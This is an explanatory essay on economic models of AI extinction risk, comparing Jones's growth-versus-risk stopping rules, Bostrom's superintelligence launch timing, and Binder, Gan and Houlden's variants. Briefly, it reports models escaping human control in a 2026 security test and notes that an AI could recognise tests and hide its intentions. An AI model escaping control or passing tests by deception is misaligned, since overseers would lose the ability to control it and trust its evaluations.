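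### How long to leave the AI on

Suppose someone can switch an advanced AI on and off. While it is on, consumption per person grows at a rate g of 10% a year, and each year there is a probability δ that everyone dies. When it is off, both the growth and the danger stop. A social planner, an imaginary official who wants the greatest total well-being, chooses T, the number of years to keep the AI on. To keep the algebra short, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so humanity either dies immediately or lives at the higher level of consumption from then on.

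After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e<sup>gT</sup>, and the chance of survival is e<sup>−δT</sup>. If u(c) is the well-being a person gets from a year at consumption c, the planner wants to make this as large as possible:

e<sup>−δT</sup> × u(c₀e<sup>gT</sup>).

One more year of AI costs a probability δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by gc, and each extra unit of consumption adds u′(c) to well-being. The planner should therefore continue as long as

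δ × u(c) < gc × u′(c).

Dividing both sides by δcu′(c) gives the stopping rule. The planner switches the AI off when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. US government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 per year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today.

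With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. The value of a year of life, v, is initially only six years of consumption, which is less than 10, so the planner switches the AI on. As people get richer, another year of life becomes more valuable relative to another rise in income, and the planner stops the AI when v reaches 10.

### Why one parameter matters so much

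How rich people are by then depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Jones uses a standard formula from economics:

u(c) = ū + c<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1.

The parameter γ is the curvature of the utility function. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar is worth half as much to the richer person when γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter as much when γ = 2, and an eighth as much when γ = 3.

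The constant ū makes living better than being dead, which is assigned a well-being of zero. Jones sets today's American consumption to 1 and chooses ū so that v equals 6 at that level, which gives ū values of 6, 7 and 6.5 for the three values of γ. When γ is above 1, ū is also the upper limit on well-being.

Putting the formula into the stopping rule gives these results for a 1% yearly risk:

| γ | When to stop | Rise in consumption | Years of AI | Total risk of extinction |
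|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c = 10 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 = 10 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 = 10 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

In all three cases v has to rise from 6 to 10. With logarithmic utility, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% annual growth this takes 40 years, over which a 1% annual risk of extinction leaves a 67% chance of survival. With γ = 2, v rises linearly with consumption, and consumption only has to grow by 57%.

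A 55-fold rise would far exceed the growth in American income per person since 1870, which is about 18-fold. It would be comparable to the gap in living standards between Americans and people in the poorest countries, which is about 50-fold. Even so, Jones said in San Francisco that he was "not log utility at all", because there was no way he would take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone.

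The planner would choose to run a 33% risk but would tolerate a higher one. A 55-fold gain in consumption raises well-being from 6 to 10, so if the choice were all of that gain or none, the planner would take it at any risk below 1 − 6/10, or 40%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, at six years of consumption, so the planner never switches the AI on. This holds for every value of γ, because Jones made v equal 6 today in each case. The planner switches the AI on only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%.

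A safer AI can also lead the planner to accept more total risk. If the yearly risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, a planner with logarithmic utility runs the AI for 140 years, and the total risk of extinction rises from 33% to 50%. By then people would be consuming 1.2 million times as much as today. Nobody knows what such consumption would be worth, so this result mostly shows that logarithmic utility works badly at extremes. With γ = 2, the same improvement in safety raises the total risk only from about 4% to 5%.

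### One risk, taken once

Nobody knows the yearly risk, and the answer depends heavily on it. Jones's other model avoids assuming a value. Here δ is a single probability that everyone dies when humanity adopts AI, and he calculates how large it could be before adoption stopped being worthwhile. If U is total well-being over time, the cutoff is

δ* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

This is the same as 1 − A/B in the simple decision rule. The work lies in estimating the two values of U.

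Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year, roughly the American average for the past 150 years, and 1% of people die each year. This implies a life expectancy of 100 years, because the chance of dying in his model doesn't depend on age. The planner discounts the future at 1% a year, after allowing for births. AI brings either 10% annual growth or what Jones calls a singularity, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. It may also halve mortality, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

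| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The top row is very close to logarithmic utility (γ = 1). When γ is 1 or lower, infinite consumption brings infinite well-being, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is one reason to prefer a higher γ.

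With γ = 2, even infinite wealth adds little to well-being, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If people would otherwise stay at 6 forever, the cutoff would be 1 − 6/7, or one in seven. But ordinary growth of 2% a year also moves them towards 7, only more slowly, and on Jones's assumptions this halves the cutoff to one in 14, the 7.1% in the table. Growth of 10% a year brings people close to 7 within a few decades, so even that justifies a 4.9% risk.

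If γ is 2 or more, Jones's figures imply that even unlimited abundance would not justify a 10% risk, the low end of Musk's estimate, unless people also lived longer.

### Why longer life counts for more

Halving mortality raises the highest acceptable extinction risk from 1.9% to 26.5% when γ = 3, because the ceiling on well-being from wealth doesn't apply to extra years of life. Someone who already lives well gains much more from living twice as long than from being twice as rich.

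The planner discounts the future at 1% a year and people die at 1% a year, so the value of future well-being falls by 2% a year. A steady level of well-being is then worth 1/0.02, or 50 times its yearly amount. If mortality falls to 0.5%, it is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 times that amount. The cutoff for extinction risk is therefore 1 − 50/67, or 25%.

Curvature hardly affects this result. If AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, Jones's formula would give cutoffs of 28%, 26% and 25% for the three values of γ. When γ is 3, raising growth to 10% as well adds only about one percentage point. The medical benefits that developers describe therefore matter far more to the case for taking the risk than the economic ones.

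Jones said in his talk, "I don't care what kills me, I care about not dying." He had thought he would accept a risk of about half a percent and was surprised to find that his preferences might support 25%. He added that nobody should run such a risk without first trying to reduce it.

Jones's scenario is generous because it assumes everyone gets the longer life from the first day. A smaller medical advance would justify a smaller risk. If AI reduced yearly deaths by a tenth, longer life alone would justify a risk of up to about 5%.

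### Giving the future more weight

People who care about future generations usually want a low discount rate, which makes the planner more cautious if AI brings only wealth. Jones lowers the discount rate, after births, from 1% to −0.45%. (The rate can be negative because births add people who count. With a birth rate of 1%, the rate before births would be 0.55%.) The cutoff for infinite consumption then falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% when γ = 3. It approaches zero as the planner gives more weight to the future. Ordinary growth would bring later generations close to the ceiling anyway, so a singularity would add little to the welfare that extinction would eliminate.

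If AI also halves mortality, giving the future more weight instead raises the cutoff, from 30% to 91% when γ = 2 and from 27% to 91% when γ = 3. With this greater weight, the planner's discount rate and mortality together reduce the value of the future by 0.55% a year without AI, but by only 0.05% a year with it. A steady stream of well-being is worth 11 times as much at the lower rate, so the cutoff is about 1 − 1/11, or 91%.

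Most of that gain comes from additional people. Jones keeps births at a fixed share of the population, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster forever. A planner who barely discounts the future will accept almost any risk to get that growth.

Jones argues that his point doesn't require permanent population growth. He imagines the same number of people being born every year, with each living twice as long. The population doubles once and then stays level, and a planner who didn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk. This supports his claim that concern for the future can favour taking the risk. But the cutoff has dropped from 91% to 50%, so it depends heavily on the assumption about births.

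In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), the blogger harsimony found a related problem. The cutoff rises linearly with the rate of population growth after AI, so a planner who expected enough extra people would accept near-certain extinction. Anyone who applied the rule to each new decision about AI would eventually lose everything. In one of harsimony's alternatives, where extra people add less and less value, the cutoff falls to 8%.

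Jones later revised the model. Tom Houlden explains in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) that the new version separates how much people discount their own later years from how much society discounts later generations. If people discount their own lives at 1% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 again gives a cutoff of about 25%. In slides for a later talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones says the cutoff is the same even if society doesn't discount later generations. The number of generations doesn't affect the cutoff because each one gains in the same proportion from longer life and each is lost if humanity dies out.

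This seems to contradict the argument that counting future people should push the cutoff towards zero. The results differ because that argument assumes that if humanity refuses AI, people could still build it later or get its benefits some other way. In Jones's model, refusing means people go on dying at the present rate forever, as if medicine would never improve without AI. If ordinary medicine could halve mortality in 50 years, the cutoff based on longer life alone would fall from 25% to about 16%, even with Jones's original discounting. If later generations were not discounted, it would fall to almost zero, because only the people alive in those 50 years would benefit from the gamble.

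### How much the numbers can bear

Jones describes the yearly risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". He chose them to show how the model works and doesn't offer the results as predictions or advice. The cutoffs in the one-time model don't depend on those values, but using the cutoffs still requires an estimate of the actual risk to compare them with.

The value of γ is also uncertain. Harsimony puts the measured figure at around 1.5, between the values Jones uses. At γ = 1.5, his formula gives a cutoff of about 10% for 10% growth without longer life. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk was just over 10%, so a small change in γ could change whether growth alone justified that risk. In the San Francisco talk, Jones gave cutoffs of 2% for γ = 2 and 0.5% for γ = 3, less than half those in the working paper. He has also suggested that entrepreneurs may be less averse to risk than other people,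 which matters if they make the decision.

The $10 million value of preventing a death is less controversial, but it reflects choices about small risks. Governments use it to decide how safe to make a bridge or a highway. A person who would accept $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death might refuse any amount of money for a 1-in-3 risk. Jones has to use his utility function to extrapolate from small risks to large ones, and nobody can test the result by watching what people do at such high risks.

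Jones chose 10% growth as an assumption generous to AI. If AI raised growth from 2% to only 3%, the cutoffs that assume AI doesn't lengthen life would fall to about 6.5%, 1.5% and 0.7% for the three values of γ. Economists still disagree about which growth rate is more likely. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe a modest scenario in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, and an extreme one in which growth reaches 15% a year. They don't say how likely either scenario is, and they leave out catastrophic risk.

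The trade could be worse than the original model implies, because the model assumes that the benefits and harms both arrive on the first day. In slides for another talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones emphasises "weak links", the tasks that AI can't yet do and that hold back everything else. Because of them, the benefits may arrive slowly while the harms come quickly. If infinite consumption came 25 years after the risk, the 7.1% cutoff for γ = 2 would fall to 2.8%.

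**Rich and poor.** An extra dollar is worth more to a poor person, so poor people have a higher cutoff in the model. With logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American would never switch the AI on. Someone living on a fiftieth of American consumption would run it for 29 years and accept a total risk of 44%. The two can't choose separately, because an extinction would kill both of them. Jones also assumes that the gains reach everyone equally. If the money goes to shareholders instead, the poor person has no reason to accept the risk.

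Jones fitted the formula to the average American, and with a higher γ it gives implausible results for poor people. When γ = 3, anyone who consumes less than about $11,000 a year has a well-being below zero, which implies they would be better off dead. This group includes a large part of humanity, and hardly any of them would agree. The general point that poorer people have more to gain from growth still holds, but the model needs different values for ū or γ to give a cutoff for the whole world.

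**Extinction and separate deaths.** The planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. At the end of the working paper, Jones acknowledges that many people think the two are not equivalent and that this could lower the cutoffs. He doesn't calculate by how much, but if extinction counted as a further loss worth ten times the status quo, the cutoff for γ = 2 with 10% growth and halved mortality would fall from 29% to 3.6%. Without the halved mortality, it would fall from 4.9% to about 0.5%.

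## Nick Bostrom's model: longer lives against extinction

Jones found that longer life could justify a much larger extinction risk than wealth could. Bostrom leaves out economic growth and counts mainly years of life in his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He calculates whether launching superintelligence would give people more years on average, and how long to wait before launching it.

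Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, so only people alive now count. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether the world is a simulation, whether digital minds matter morally and how to compare infinite amounts of value. He thinks these are important but that including them would obscure simpler points. They could also make the calculation unworkable, because people's expected lifespans might be infinite with or without superintelligence.

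Bostrom warns at the start of the online version that judging which timing is best "all things considered" would require weighing other important factors. He also advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers. In the PDF he writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the online version he writes only that this "becomes plausible".

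### Forty years against 1,400

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Bostrom estimates that the average person would live another 40 years without it. He gets this by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding.

Bostrom assumes that, with superintelligence, rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.05% to 0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in those countries die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If the risk stayed at 0.07% a year, people would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

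If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence somehow failed to stop ageing and added only 20 years, people would have 60 years instead of 40, and the cutoff would be 33%. A 5% risk needs far less. It passes if success adds a little over two years to the average life.

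The general formula also allows for better lives. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching now is better than never launching if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Life expectancy is 1/m, so when quality of life doesn't change, the cutoff is given by the simple decision rule 1 − A/B, with value measured in years of life. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the cutoff for the 60-year case doubles to 67%, while the cutoff for the 1,400-year case rises only from 97.1% to 98.6%.

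Bostrom adds that people might tolerate an even higher probability of building a superintelligence with the wrong goals, plausibly up to 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. On his figures, accepting 100% would require at least a 3% chance that the system would both leave everyone alive and give them the 1,400 years.

Survival could also be worse than death. *Nick Bostrom*, a short online summary of the paper, lists the neglect of such outcomes among the paper's biggest weaknesses, and gives the permanent victory of one's political enemies as an easily imagined example. If failure meant living 1,400 years, each as bad as a year after success would be good, the cutoff would fall from 97% to 49%.

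### When to launch

People could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's timing model, research lowers the risk from AI by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying. If the risk today is p₀, the risk after t years is p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>, where r is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. The average number of years people have left is then

E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m₀t</sup>)/m₀ + e<sup>−m₀t</sup> × (1 − p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>)/m₁.

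The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies three things: the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that the launch goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety never improves, r is zero and p* is 97%, the same cutoff as before. If the risk falls by 10% a year, p* is only 19%. So the option of waiting for a safer system rules out most of the risks that were acceptable in the simple model.

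The delays below come from Bostrom's table, and the cutoffs follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch once risk is down to | Delay from 5% | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
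| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The 31-year entry in this table corrects a misprint in Bostrom's, which gives 14.3 years. A reader who programmed the model got 31.4 years, which is consistent with the formula.

In the model, it is best to launch at once even at a 95% risk if safety research is making no progress, because a 5% chance of 1,400 more years of life is worth 70 years on average and people would otherwise have 40. The optimal delay is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. Very fast progress soon makes the risk low enough to launch, while with hardly any progress, people die during the wait and the survivors face almost the same danger. From a starting risk of 50%, no constant rate of progress justifies waiting more than ten years.

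If a 20% risk of extinction falls by a tenth each year, another year of research lowers it by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each of them would have had an 80% chance of a very long life if the AI had been launched immediately. That is a loss of about two points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is only eight months.

That 2.5% is too high, and it makes short delays look much more harmful than they are. The model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year at any age, so an average of 40 remaining years requires one person in 40 to die every year. In reality only about 0.75% die each year, because most people are still young. Putting 0.75% into the formula extends the delay in this example from eight months to about 11 years. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as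 they age. For a 5% risk that falls by 10% a year, launching at once is still optimal in the model.

Under the model, the remaining delay gets shorter as the risk from AI falls, so another reader was wrong to think it would put off the launch forever. He argued that if the best delay is three years today, it will still be three years next year, because the model always counts whoever is alive at the time. Bostrom is more worried about ordinary procrastination. Each time the launch date arrives, the people in charge may think "not today", especially if they are neither old nor ill.

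### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Discounting makes people more willing to wait, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future while the danger is close. A discount rate of 3% lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years. If safety never improves, the same rate lowers the cutoff from 97% to 44%. The 30% figure quoted earlier for this rate is lower because it is based on everyone otherwise living exactly 40 more years. In Bostrom's model they may die at any time, so they have a little less to lose.

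With discounting, the best delay can be so long that in practice it means never. If an 80% risk fell by only 0.1% a year, for example, the best delay would be 612 years, by which time about 2,000 of the people now alive would be left in the model.

Bostrom admits he picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate his point, but at a 3% discount rate, a longer lifespan would barely change the result. Replacing 1,400 years with immortality raises the cutoff only from 44% to 45%.

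The better life would be after the launch, the earlier the best launch date. If a year after the launch is worth twice as much as a year before it, the discount rate is 3%, and the risk falls by 10% a year, the best delay drops to zero for an initial risk of 20%. For an initial risk of 50%, it drops from 11.3 years to 6.7. Beyond a certain point, an even better life after the launch mainly gives people more reason to reduce the risk first. At the same rate of safety progress, launching at once is best only if the risk is below about 34%, however good life would become.

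A higher discount rate can shorten the delay instead of lengthening it if life would improve enough. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year and no change in quality of life, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the delay from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same increase shortens the delay from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

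For the diminishing value of extra years, Bostrom uses the utility function

u(x) = x<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ),

where x is the total amount of life after adjusting for quality and discounting. He sets γ at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. This γ describes how people value extra life, so it isn't comparable with Jones's values of 1 to 3, which describe how they value extra income. It makes people a little more cautious. With the 3% discount rate and the doubled quality of life, the delay for a 20% risk rises from nothing to 1.1 years, and for a 50% risk from 6.7 years to 8.4.

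A γ of 0.26 may be too low. Someone with that γ would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, as Bostrom expects most people would, but would accept the gamble if the chance of dying were 40%. Anyone who finds that reckless would need a higher γ, which favors waiting longer.

Even with all three adjustments, the best time to launch in Bostrom's model can be when the risk of extinction is still high. If the risk starts at 50% or more and falls by 10% a year, the best time is when it reaches about 21%.

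### A pause after the system is built

A more detailed version of the model includes the burst of learning that Bostrom expects once developers have the actual system to probe and can use it to help with the research. Progress then slows down as they run out of easy problems. He divides the time after the system exists into four stages. In the main version, they would affect a 20% risk as follows:

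| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid progress | 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 10.5% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 8.1% |
| Very slow progress | Unlimited | 2% | Approaches zero |

If such a system existed today, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a 5% risk, 1.3 years for a 20% or 50% risk, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80% or more. All three pauses end exactly when one of the assumed stages ends, so their length depends mostly on the stage lengths Bostrom assumed. The model gives a good reason to pause while researchers are learning quickly and to launch when progress slows, but nobody knows how long the rapid progress would last.

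Bostrom's slogan for building quickly and then pausing is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is 20% today, and research before it exists lowers the risk by 10% a year. If developers could build it immediately, the best plan in the model would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 10.5%. If they took five years to build it and then paused for 3.6 months, they would launch four years later than under the first plan, at a risk of 8.2%.

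The faster plan is defensible on the person-affecting view, because its extra risk comes to about 185 million expected deaths, fewer than the about 250 million people who would die of ordinary causes in those four years. But this comparison depends on the burst of safety progress. If building the system didn't speed up safety research, developers would have given up five years of preparation for nothing.

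The model also assumes that the system can't cause a catastrophe until someone launches it. That assumption is hard to rely on, since OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that some of its models had escaped human control during a security test. If a superintelligence could do the same, most of the risk would come from building it, so developers would need to slow down before they built it.

It is also unclear who could enforce the pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer pausing while it is still ahead, because this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the leading companies are only a few months ahead, which is too short for a pause of 1.3 years. A pause longer than their lead would need rivals or governments to cooperate. He suggests that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that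 their biggest AI centres are idle.

### Launching after tests

In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. The initial probability of extinction may be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time.

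If developers ran one such test before doing any safety work, a pass would lower their estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The tests are good at identifying very risky systems but poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time.

Developers should then choose a policy instead of a launch date. They should launch if the results are good enough and otherwise keep working. If the system existed today, they would wait 1.4 years on average even when its true initial risk was only 1%, because they wouldn't know it was that safe. For a 99% risk, they would wait 8.9 years.

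Bostrom compares this policy with the best pause of fixed length in eight scenarios. Testing lengthens the average wait in four of them and shortens it in the other four. It improves the overall result in every scenario, but by less than 4%. He assumed infrequent and insensitive tests, and he says real ones might help more by showing researchers what to fix.

Real tests might also help less, because the calculation assumes that systems fail more often the more dangerous they are. An AI that recognised a test and hid its intentions could pass every time, as Hunt and Yampolskiy fear. If every dangerous system could do this, passing would not be evidence of safety, and developers should keep their estimate at 50%.

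### The premise about rejuvenation

Very high risks are acceptable in the model mainly because it assumes that superintelligence would stop ageing. Without that assumption, the simple cutoff falls from 97% to 33%. If success added only 20 years of life, the best delay for a 20% risk falling by 10% a year would also rise, from eight months to about 11 years.

Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or let people upload their minds and keep backup copies. He may be right about what is eventually possible, but the model also assumes that the new medicine reaches everyone on the day superintelligence is launched. When he discusses weaker AI systems, he says that new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to spread around the world. If the treatments arrived 20 years after superintelligence, the cutoff would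 still be about 95% without discounting, but with a 3% discount rate it would fall from 44% to 21%.

One reader complained that the paper examines the speed of safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom does test the most extreme case, in which mortality has already dropped to the level of healthy 20-year-olds by the time developers finish the system, so people expect to live for 1,400 years. A 5% starting risk then justifies a pause of 4.9 months, up from 3.6, after which they would launch with a 3.4% risk of extinction.

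They would do this because the fuller model makes life after the launch twice as good and discounts the future at 3%. Much of the case for launching at low risks therefore depends on the assumed doubling in quality of life, which was chosen for illustration. With a discount rate of 1.5%, the same people would wait 1.3 years.

### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

The reader had pointed out that the simple model would justify killing 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years of life. Bostrom replied that he never meant the model to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", only that life expectancy rises at any risk below that level. He also suggested that actively killing people might be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that the killing would leave a few survivors with far more life than everyone else.

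The first part of this reply fits his stated limits but fits the paper's abstract badly, since he writes there that his models suggest "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". The reader also pointed out that the problem remains in the timing model. For a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still 32%, which gives people today an average of 774 years of life. The corresponding policy would kill 32% of the population so that the others could live longer.

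A different example avoids the issue of killing. Suppose superintelligence would give 1,400 years to a random 1% of people and nothing to anyone else. Average life expectancy after a success would be about 54 years, so a 25% risk that everyone dies would be acceptable under the simple model. Yet 99% of people would face a one-in-four chance of death and gain nothing if the gamble succeeded. People who cared only about their average number of years could still accept the gamble before they knew who would win, but few people would accept it.

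### People who do not exist yet

Leaving future people out of the model affects its result more than any of the numbers. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* explains why this choice can seem reasonable. If nobody creates a person who would have had a good life, no existing person is worse off, so failing to create that person seems to wrong no one. The paper also gives the main reason to resist this argument, which is that future lives could contain everything that makes present lives valuable, including joy, knowledge and love.

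Bostrom once gave future people enormous weight. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which values a cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point at at least 100 million lives. About 62 million people die each year, so on that estimate a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, rather than the roughly three-quarters of a percentage point needed if only people alive now count.

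Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause". He expects Bostrom to tell critics that he was only calculating what one moral view implies, while readers take the paper as a recommendation to hurry. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and leaving the other analysis for a future that may never come.

Bostrom answered online critics much as Häggström predicted, and added that his earlier papers had likewise studied the impersonal view on its own. This is a good defence of the method, but it would defend the paper better if he had included even a rough estimate of how much the answer changes when future people are given a little weight.

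One reader added future generations to Bostrom's model by assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them. If the risk of extinction started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, people would wait 11 years to launch the AI instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would drop from about 19% to 6%. Every launch in Bostrom's basic timing table would come at least four years later, including those that had been immediate.

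The reader admits that the method is crude. Delay would also be pointless in some cases, such as if safety never improves and people die waiting for nothing. But where research is making AI safer, people who expect to live for more than a thousand years can, by waiting, cut the danger to everyone who comes after them by two-thirds and still expect to live for a thousand years.

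## Models that add delay, safety spending and growth without AI

In Bostrom's model, the harm from delay is that some people die before the launch. Binder's simple model of AGI deployment, published five years earlier, counts the survival of humanity instead, which lengthens the best delay from months to decades. Other economists have changed the assumptions about what happens if humanity holds back, or asked how much people should pay to make AI safer.

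### Waiting for humanity's sake

Let b be the yearly chance that something other than AI ends humanity, and let the risk of a launch fall as p₀e<sup>−rt</sup> while safety research continues. Humanity gets through t years of waiting with probability e<sup>−bt</sup>, so the chance that everything goes well is

S(t) = e<sup>−bt</sup> × (1 − p₀e<sup>−rt</sup>).

If the launch risk is now p, another year of waiting gains about r × p, the fall in that risk. It costs about b × (1 − p), the chance that another disaster ends a humanity whose launch would have succeeded. The two are equal when the launch risk has dropped to

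p* = b/(b + r).

In Binder's example, b is 0.1% and the launch risk falls by 10% a year (r ≈ 0.105), which gives the cutoff of about 1% mentioned earlier. A launch risk of 20% would take 29 years to fall that far. Waiting that long would give humanity a 96% chance of success, compared with 80% if it launched today. The remaining 4% is mostly the chance that something else ends humanity during the wait.

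For the same 20% risk falling at the same rate, Bostrom's basic model gives a delay of eight months. The two formulas are nearly identical, but the harm from waiting is the 2.5% of people who die each year in Bostrom's model and a 0.1% chance of extinction in Binder's.

Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. A 5% risk would be rational if other threats add up to about 0.55% a year, or if safety research lowers the launch risk by only about 2% a year. The first condition looks too pessimistic. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points from AI. The other two points come to less than 0.03% a year, which would lower Binder's cutoff for an acceptable launch risk to about 0.3%.

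Selfish actors would accept more risk. A government that fears nuclear attack cares about its own destruction, which is more likely than the end of humanity. If it put the risk of its own destruction at 1% a year, it would launch AI once the risk from AI had fallen to about 9%. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire, by making a launch safe enough for such a government but not for everyone else. In the model, though, that government would launch even without the technique once the risk had fallen to 9%, so the technique does harm only if the longer wait would have let others stop the launch or make it safer.

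In Binder's model, the only benefit of superintelligence is protection from other threats. Binder leaves out wealth and longer lives, and treats every success as equally good.

### What a month of delay buys

In Binder's model, launch risk falls with time. But in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), delay without safety learning doesn't make AI safer and only lengthens people's exposure to existing systems.

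Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of running an AI system from the danger of building a stronger one. A pause stops the second danger but not the first. Waiting is worthwhile if

m × A > w,

where m is the fraction of later danger that a month of safety research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current system for another month.

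Gan applies this to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. A month of research at the usual level removes about 8% of the later danger. At the start, the current system is almost harmless, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. By month 16, the system is so dangerous, and so close to outperforming top experts, that waiting adds more risk than it removes.

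A 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause at the end. Gan finds that a later pause is clearly better only if stronger systems both make safety research much more productive and make early lessons stop applying. If safety research becomes three times as productive and half the early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts in month nine and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

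These percentages depend on a guess about safety research, because nobody has measured how much danger a month of research removes. Gan chose the 8% to make the model match the AI Futures Project's judgment that regulation could reduce the risk to about 40%. He also doesn't set a cutoff for acceptable risk. Under one of his policies, an 8% risk remains and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but he reports the risk and the loss separately.

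### Growth that continues without AI

In the first of Jones's models, a planner chooses how many years to run a dangerous AI, and economic growth stops when the AI is switched off. Houlden instead assumes that the economy keeps growing at 2% a year after that. For a planner with almost logarithmic utility, an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction is then worth running for 15 years rather than 37, which lowers the total risk the planner accepts from 31% to 14%. With γ = 2, the planner runs the AI for 4.5 years in Jones's model but never switches it on in Houlden's version.

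The AI is less attractive because it adds only eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and because extinction would destroy a future in which people would have grown richer without it.

The option to pause has a less consistent effect. Houlden considers a six-month pause before running an AI that brings 30% growth, and assumes the pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause leaves people worse off because it delays the growth. It helps only if extra wealth keeps much of its value and either people discount the future slowly or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%.

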